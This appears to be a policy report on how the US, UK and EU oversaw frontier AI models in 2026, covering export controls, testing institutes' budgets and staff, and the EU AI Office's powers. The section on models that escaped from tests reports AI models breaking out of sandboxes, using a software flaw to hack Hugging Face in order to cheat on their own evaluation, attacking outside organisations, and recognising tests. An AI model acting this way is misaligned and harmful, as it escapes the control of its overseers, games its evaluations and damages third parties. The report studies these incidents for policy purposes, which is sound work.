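The department began to lift the controls after two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners". Listed companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign staff and Anthropic's. S&P Global reported that Commerce had partly reversed the restriction by the end of the month, after about two and a half weeks of negotiation.

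### The request to OpenAI

By then the White House had intervened again, this time before a release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few government-approved partners. An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had also spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

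OpenAI staggered the rollout at the White House's request, not under a legal order. It began with 20 partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its cooperation voluntary but did not want the process to become the "long-term default". The model had not crossed the critical threshold for cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

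CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and on 7 July the company announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the launch, but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said that the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". His account is some evidence that the review improved the release, although neither side has published what changed.

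Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the new arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Companies subject to it would have had no published criteria to consult and nowhere to appeal. Even Sacks, who had defended the order to Anthropic, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

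It is hard to say how voluntary OpenAI's cooperation was. The company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain it. But a government's request is difficult to refuse when it has just forced a rival's product off the market. When a congressman asked Kessler what authority would bring the next developer forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

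### Voluntary review, a pact and a task force

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify.

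This order's section on frontier models does not authorize a licensing requirement, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, including export controls. That wording is narrower than a ban on mandatory licensing, which is how R Street and the White House official who disputed the "green light" described the order.

On 4 August, officials took the leading developers through the resulting framework at the White House. They did not plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, citing sources. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but officials have not clearly defined either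 term. It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. During the review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, which could reduce the risks of internal use, but only at companies that volunteer and only for up to 30 days.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a continuation of self-regulation. *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), from China's national radio (央广网), lists four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models and stop them from breaking into other systems, make an internal team responsible for those controls, bring in independent reviewers, and have a committee of independent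 directors make sure it fixes any problems. The pact includes no government enforcement and no penalties. The FTC might bring a deception case against a company that publicly promised an outside review and then skipped it, which is probably the nearest thing to a sanction.

Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, October). Trump had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A president can create a task force without Congress, but cannot give it powers over private companies unless a statute provides them. The Force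 can coordinate agencies that already have such powers or ask developers to cooperate, as the White House did with OpenAI.

### California and New York

State laws go further, because they impose binding duties specifically on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, had recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It favoured more disclosure of developers' safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation. SB 53 contains the first three but does not require third-party evaluation.

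The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for the large developers that would pay it. The Act also does not create a technical team to help the Office of Emergency Services evaluate models.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes duties much like California's, but it also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to administer them. The office can write rules and charge developers fees, and it must publish an annual report. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office is the closest thing in the United States to a dedicated AI supervisor, though how close will depend on whom it hires.

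Neither state can stop a developer from releasing a model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to defeat each one in court. It has intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law (Pillsbury, 2026). A draft bill in Congress in June 2026 would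 have suspended some state laws, but most Democrats thought the override too broad. SB 53 remains in force.

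## Why do public testing bodies lack staff, money and access?

Both the order to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI depended on someone in government being able to judge whether a model was dangerous. That job falls mainly to CAISI in the United States and to UK AISI in Britain. UK AISI has far more money and staff, so comparing the two helps show which problems a bigger budget would solve.

### What the two institutes cost

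Published figures for CAISI's annual budget range from $10 million to $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives $10 million, the amount Congress appropriated for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP, a Washington think tank, gives $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. That loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended in September, so the lower figure is the better guide to what CAISI can count on.

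CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which it drew up before Mythos came out, lists a base of $11 million for the centre and requests another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the total at $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment that the submission counts separately. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million, and that carrying out all its tasks under the administration's own AI plan would cost $84 million.

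The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports £360 million of government backing for UK AISI, but this is not an annual budget. ABC News says CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of UK AISI's yearly budget, while Transformer says UK AISI's funding is almost six times CAISI's $15 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million (£60–70 million) a year. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, about 16 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation. IFP calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does.

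Britain's science department, DSIT (2026), reports that UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. Transformer reports that UK AISI has over three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests CAISI employs a few dozen people.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual money | $10 million from Congress in 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan | About $80–90 million, inferred from press comparisons |
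| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's (Transformer) | More than 100 technical staff (DSIT) |
| Pay | $143,913 or $169,279 for the AI scientists it wants to add (NIST) | Up to £145,000, or about $195,000, below senior leaders (The New York Times) |
| Leadership | No permanent director since July 2026 | Two directors |
| Publication | No model assessments since June 2026 | Publishes research but keeps much of it private |

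### CAISI's directors and its reports

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

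The administration ordered a stop to publishing model assessments only months after its own budget request had sought $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. NIST had planned to measure the centre's performance by the number of reports it published, and expected four in 2027 without the extra money and eight with it. In May the Commerce Department had taken down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with developers without explanation. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

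The White House has meanwhile become more involved in the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

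There are practical arguments for the move. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions about AI. The events of June support this, as CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model without much influence on what happened next. Officials would find it harder to overlook testers who work in the same building. Some supporters also hope the move will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

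Critics worry that political staff could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Staff could also exaggerate a flaw in a model from a company they dislike. Burns's removal makes both worries more credible. When CAISI published its assessments, outsiders could compare them with what the government did. Now that it no longer publishes them, a suppressed finding would probably become public only through a leak. An informal reporting line also makes it hard for Congress to establish who overruled whom. The move may well get test results to the president's advisers faster, but everyone else has less reason to trust the results if they aren't published.

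### Pay and hiring

NIST's request would pay for 34 new posts at CAISI, including AI scientists, evaluators and specialists in offensive hacking. Most of the technical posts pay either $143,913 or $169,279. The New York Times reports that many people at UK AISI turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Someone who gave up $2 million a year for the higher NIST salary would earn over 90% less.

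Technology companies pay much of that money in shares, and officials who judge a company generally have to sell any stake in it. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, sold his shares in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for $900 billion. Hogarth called selling "expensive" but right. Few engineers could afford to do the same, but a government that dropped the rule would have people assessing models in which they had a financial interest.

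Federal pay rules make it hard to narrow the gap. The ordinary pay scale in Washington stopped at $195,200 in 2025. IFP says CAISI would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than that to compete, which it can do only through special job categories. Hiring is also slow. In its plan, NIST assumes that the 34 posts will provide only 25 full-time staff in the first year, because some will stay empty for months. Anyone who works on classified tests also needs a security clearance.

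IFP estimates that an evaluator paid $195,200 costs about $350,000 a year with benefits and other overheads. At that rate, CAISI's whole appropriation would pay for 28 evaluators, with almost nothing left for other staff, contractors or computing.

### Secure computing

Evaluators usually need much less computing power than developers, because they don't train the models. IFP budgets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $6 million of its $84 million estimate. NIST's request includes $1.8 million for equipment. Britain had promised its AI testers priority use of Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer it opened in July 2025. The US government also has powerful machines, but they belong mainly to the Department of Energy.

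Evaluators spend little on computing partly because they normally test a model on the developer's own servers, so the developer may be able to see the questions. If an evaluator asks how to make a particular pathogen more contagious, the question may contain information the government wants to keep secret. The developer could also learn what the test covers and train the next model to pass it. To avoid these problems, the institute needs either a protected system at the company or a copy of the model on government machines. Government machines would have to be secure enough to hold classified questions and model weights that foreign spies would like to steal. An institute can't rent such a system at short notice when a model arrives.

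### Access that others can withdraw

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to get both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). DSIT reported in July that the institute had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers.

By late September this access was in doubt. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports that the White House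 had changed its mind. UK AISI's staff and budget did not affect any of this, and Britain had no law it could use to require access to the models.

American agencies have had trouble getting access too. IFP reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend the country's power grids and water systems against hackers, still did not have Mythos weeks after its release.

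Access can also be too shallow. According to The New York Times, UK AISI does not receive information about how developers train their top models. Its evaluators can see how a model answers their questions, but they can't check whether the developer trained it on similar ones. This matters more as models become better at recognising tests, a problem the institute is studying. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may give evaluators false confidence.

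### How many evaluators would be enough?

Public testing bodies have little time even when a developer cooperates. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The White House's voluntary scheme allows up to 30 days.

Testing is hard to do quickly. IFP points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it, which lets it use tools and work through long tasks, so evaluators have to try different set-ups to find out what it can do. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, and whether a failure was due to a badly written question. Some tests also take a lot of work to build. One of UK AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours.

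New models also arrive quickly. When Britain merged its science department into a larger one in 2026, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that the upheaval would last 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. At that pace, eight developers would together release 24 models a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that 24 evaluations a year each take 30 person-weeks, such as ten people working for three weeks, and that an evaluator works 45 weeks a year. The evaluations would take 720 person-weeks in total, so 16 full-time evaluators could do all of them if the releases were evenly spaced.

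Suppose that four models arrive in the same month and each needs ten evaluators for three weeks. The institute would need 40 people to test them all at once. With only 16, it could put four people on each model, but the evaluations would then take seven and a half weeks. If it gave each model a full team of ten, some models would have to wait. If developers allowed only two weeks for each test, the institute would need 60 people to test all four at once.

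An institute therefore has to staff for the busiest month. At IFP's rate of $350,000 each, 16 evaluators would cost $5.6 million a year and 40 would cost $14 million, more than CAISI's entire appropriation. The institute could need more evaluators than that, because a biologist can't stand in for a hacking specialist. Outside contractors could cover part of the peak, but only if they already had clearances and knew the tests.

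In the example, the 40 evaluators would spend 40% of their time on new releases and the rest on other work, such as building tests, re-examining models after updates and investigating incidents. A finance ministry therefore need not worry that they would be idle for much of the year. IFP expects the need for engineers to fall after the first few years, because many tests can run for years before they need major changes. That seems optimistic, since a test of dangerous capabilities stops being informative once every new model passes it.

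UK AISI has tested a little over one model a month since its creation in November 2023, and its technical staff also do long-term research. With 24 releases a year, it would have to work about twice as fast or leave some models untested.

### How Britain recruited strong staff

UK AISI is the best evidence that governments can hire people who understand frontier models. According to UK AISI, its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

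The institute probably attracted staff for reasons other than pay. Its usual ceiling of £145,000 is worth about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the ordinary American scale, though its larger budget lets it hire more people at that rate. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023, so it had political backing from the start. It hired well-known researchers early, and good researchers like to work with one another. It could also let them study models before the public saw them. Some employees described their time there to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests that many will leave after a few years and the institute will have to keep recruiting.

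The AI Security Institute's leaders have also been close to decision-makers. Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, was the institute's chief technology officer while advising the prime minister on AI. She became its vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont, the interim director until this year, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute has had turnover, but nobody has stopped it from publishing. By the end of November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026) were signing its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as directors.

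These advantages seem to have helped. The New York Times reports that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable all list vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which could have reported its findings privately.

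When the institute finds a flaw, the developer decides what to do about it. Davies says companies try to fix the problems and report back, and they have good commercial reasons to do so. But UK AISI can't order a repair, delay a release or require a company to withdraw a model that fails its tests. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, complained in the House of Commons in May 2026 that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Hansard. She wanted mandatory vetting before release. The institute concentrates on other risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the Grok case was not a fair test of its skill. But even if its evaluators had predicted the images, they could only have asked xAI to change the model.

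## What has the EU AI Office been able to do?

Unlike UK AISI, the EU AI Office can order a developer to fix a flaw in a model and can take the model off the European market. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, which makes it the best test so far of a supervisor built for general-purpose AI. In its first four months, as far as the public record shows, it used only its power to request information.

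### What the Office can order

The powers legally belong to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Office uses them on the Commission's behalf. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a sequence of increasing severity.

| AI Act | Power over providers of general-purpose models | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies, then further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
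| Article 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| Article 93 | Require compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Article 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission can evaluate a model if the company's documents are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, formally warns of a systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control. Before demanding access or corrective measures, officials can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

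The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets officials ask for a model's weights, its source code and the servers it runs on, and for every level of access the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off logging so it can't see what the evaluators asked. On paper, the AI Office has the access that UK AISI lacks.

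The Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must have preliminary evidence that a company has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The US Commerce Department had to rely on export law to take similar action against Anthropic.

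Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and let the company's outside lawyers and experts examine the file. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, thousands of times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53.

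### How many people it has

Published staffing figures differ mainly because they count different groups. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 were in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Much of the rest of the Office does other work, such as promoting AI in Europe.

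In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people. This seems to be the same safety unit, so either a few people had left or some staff were counted differently. Days later, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that this unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people between them. The Commission had advertised for contract staff and expected about 40 more posts to open in the two units during 2027.

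If the Commission fills all of those posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Pour Demain, a European think tank, has recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office would have more than two-thirds of that number with two or three years to go, which is a respectable pace for a public body. But its workload is also growing, because amendments to the AI Act in 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, put it in charge of many finished AI products as well as the models they are built on.

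The Commission has a larger team for the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Christoph notes that this team also started with years of experience in competition cases. The AI Office has had to learn to investigate companies and to test their models at the same time.

Testing would strain the AI Office most. If one evaluation takes ten people three weeks, as in the earlier example of a testing institute, evaluating one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time would occupy 20 of the safety unit's 36 people. UK AISI has a much larger technical staff and no cases to prosecute.

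Outside experts could relieve some of the pressure. The Commission appointed 60 members to the Scientific Panel in June for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise on which models fall under the stricter rules and how to evaluate them, and the Commission can hire any member as an evaluator without an open call. But the panel is very new. It first met shortly before enforcement began, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that members first met in person on 23 November.

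Independence requirements may also limit the supply of evaluators. Before appointing one, the Commission has to consider whether the person or firm has had a contract with any AI provider in the past 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it will count against some of the people with the most relevant experience, because developers are the main customers for this kind of work. Christoph already considered qualified evaluators scarcer than the Office's own staff.

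### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. That date fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which two days later quoted Virkkunen as confirming that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the same day that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission itself gave that figure on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

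The Office asked how companies protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. It asked providers of the riskiest models extra questions. In October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office separately pressed companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

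Three weeks is quick for a new regulator. In May, Christoph had argued that the Office should start by routinely questioning companies, because bad habits would set in if it waited for a disaster. The Office did roughly that, and questioned far more companies than the few at the frontier.

The method's weakness is that it relies on companies' descriptions of themselves. In an open letter, Pour Demain, CeSIA and The Future Society, another think tank, say that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office can compare one company's answers with another's, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But if a company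 says its test environment is secure, officials can't confirm that without inspecting it.

### Models that escaped from tests

Several test environments had already failed by the time the requests went out. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

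The Commission's first public response was mild. On 31 July senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported. The power to demand answers took effect two days later. Both companies voluntarily handed over some documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

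The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk's November newsletter attributes this account to a Commission spokesperson. The question about monitoring concerns the whole industry, because a company can't promise to contain a model if it can't follow what the model is doing.

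Companies had not told the Office about every incident. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. But the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares (2026) also notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test. A supervisor that depends on companies to report their own accidents will miss some, at least until a company pays a fine for failing to report one.

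Formal investigations may be close. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

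If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies will probably argue that the Act doesn't apply. It covers providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

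The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this reading, if a company sells advanced models in Europe, an experiment that breaks into someone else's servers is evidence that the company failed in its duty to manage its models' risks. Similarly, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

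The case may depend on details that are not yet public. The exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market, so it wouldn't help a company whose model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, which suggests that it may already have been on sale there. The Commission would have a harder case if the model was unreleased. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data, and an accidental break-in fits that definition poorly.

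The Commission's reading fits the Act's aims better, because the law requires providers to address loss of control, and a company can lose control of a model well before anyone can buy it. But judges also have to respect the words "placing on the market", and a company that has never sold a particular model has a serious argument against that reading.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Signatories promise to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping those promises. Such checks may help the Commission by holding the companies to a text they have accepted,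 though they would not settle how far the law reaches.

Even if the Commission won, its strongest measures would remove a model from the European market but would not stop the company from testing its next one in California. Pandit points out that a provider can also say it has shut down the offending model and moved on to another. Pandit wants regulators to specify measures aimed at the tests themselves, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. The Commission could probably require that as a safeguard under Article 93, if the Act covers testing at all.

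### National authorities

The AI Office shares enforcement with authorities in the EU's 27 member states. If a software company builds a hospital assistant on an OpenAI model, the national authority generally supervises the assistant, while the AI Office supervises the model. If OpenAI itself sold the assistant, the AI Office would supervise both. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that EU institutions use.

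The arrangement gives the biggest AI companies a single supervisor for their own products. By contrast, Ireland's data protection authority has had to lead many of Europe's privacy cases against American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. But when one company builds the model and another builds the product, two authorities have to work out who was at fault for a failure. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that AI agents make responsibility harder to assign and that the confusion could delay intervention.

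On 2 December 2026, a ban took effect on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, as Grok did. The AI Office would enforce the ban against Grok because xAI makes both Grok and the model behind it. A national authority would usually handle a similar app from a company that had licensed someone else's model.

Member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities. Almost a year later, the European Commission stated in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating these authorities and giving them adequate resources. The Commission did not say how many countries had done either, so it is hard to judge how much of the enforcement system exists outside Brussels.

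The AI Omnibus gave national authorities more time by postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, until December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products until August 2028. But since August 2026 national authorities have had to enforce the labelling of deepfakes and the bans on manipulative systems. In a country with no functioning authority, these rules go largely unenforced against local companies, even if the AI Office does its own job well.

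### A slow start or unused powers?

One reading of these four months is that Europe passed the law first and is now building the capacity to use it. The Office sent its questions within three weeks, rejected two companies' voluntary answers as inadequate, and seems to be moving towards formal cases. More staff are due in 2027.

Four months without a fine is weak evidence of how well the AI Office can enforce its rules, because the Commission's more experienced Digital Services Act team took much longer to issue one. That Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened a case against X. Christoph observes that it imposed no fines in the first year, but that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, almost two years after the case began.

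But frontier AI changes faster than social media. A two-year case about a model that escaped in July 2026 would end in 2028, when the developer might have retired that model and released several successors. This is partly why the Commission can order interim measures, and a company would take a credible threat of them more seriously than a fine years away.

A less hopeful reading is that the Office is too small and too exposed to politics to use its stronger powers. It is not independent of the Commission, which makes its decisions and also handles Europe's trade and diplomacy with the United States. Virkkunen is pursuing a global agreement on AI safety through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and that agreement will be hard to reach without American support. Trump's administration opposes international rules, and any fine or recall in these cases would fall on an American company. Commissioners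 therefore have an obvious reason to hesitate, although there is no public evidence that this has delayed a decision.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within Europe of the pace and funding of enforcement, including from an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office already has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

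There is fairly good evidence so far on the Office's willingness to act, but almost none on whether it can judge a frontier model itself. A few lawyers can write a request for information, but to evaluate a model under Article 92, the Office would need engineers who can draw out capabilities the developer may have missed and defend their findings against the developer's own experts. The Commission could open a case against OpenAI or Anthropic with its current staff, relying mostly on documents the companies supplied. If it never demands access to their models, its decision will rest largely on the companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

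## How were other new regulators built?

After the European Central Bank began supervising banks, it took almost three years to fine one, even longer than the EU's Digital Services Act team took to fine a platform. By then it had hired more than a thousand people and formed a team for every large bank, and that early work mattered more than the fine.

Four bodies that governments created or greatly enlarged after 2010 show how differently the early years can go. The ECB took over the supervision of the euro area's largest banks after the financial crisis. The US set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in response to the same crisis to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, gained responsibility for safety on social media and search engines. The Building Safety Regulator approves work on tall residential buildings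 in England, a job that Parliament created after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017.

| | ECB banking supervision | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Ofcom (online safety) | Building Safety Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | October 2013 | July 2010 | October 2023 | April 2022 |
| Start of operations | November 2014 | July 2011 | First main duties enforceable from March 2025 | October 2023 for building approvals |
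| First penalty | August 2017: €2.5 million | July 2012: $25 million, plus about $140 million in refunds | October 2025: £20,000 | No enforcement data published by November 2026 |
| Staff | 1,073 posts for 2015, plus staff of national authorities | About 1,700 in early 2025 | 346 in March 2023, before the law passed | Nearly 500 in March 2026, plus outside specialists |
| Budget | €689.8 million spent in 2025 | Up to about $820 million for 2025, before Congress cut the limit | £66 million provisionally planned for 2024–25 | No fixed sum: varies with fees and government support |
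| Source of funds | Fees on banks | The Federal Reserve | Radio-spectrum licence receipts, then fees on companies | Fees on applicants and government money |
| Pay | Set by the ECB | Set by the director, at or above Federal Reserve levels | Set by Ofcom, outside the civil service | Within government pay guidance |

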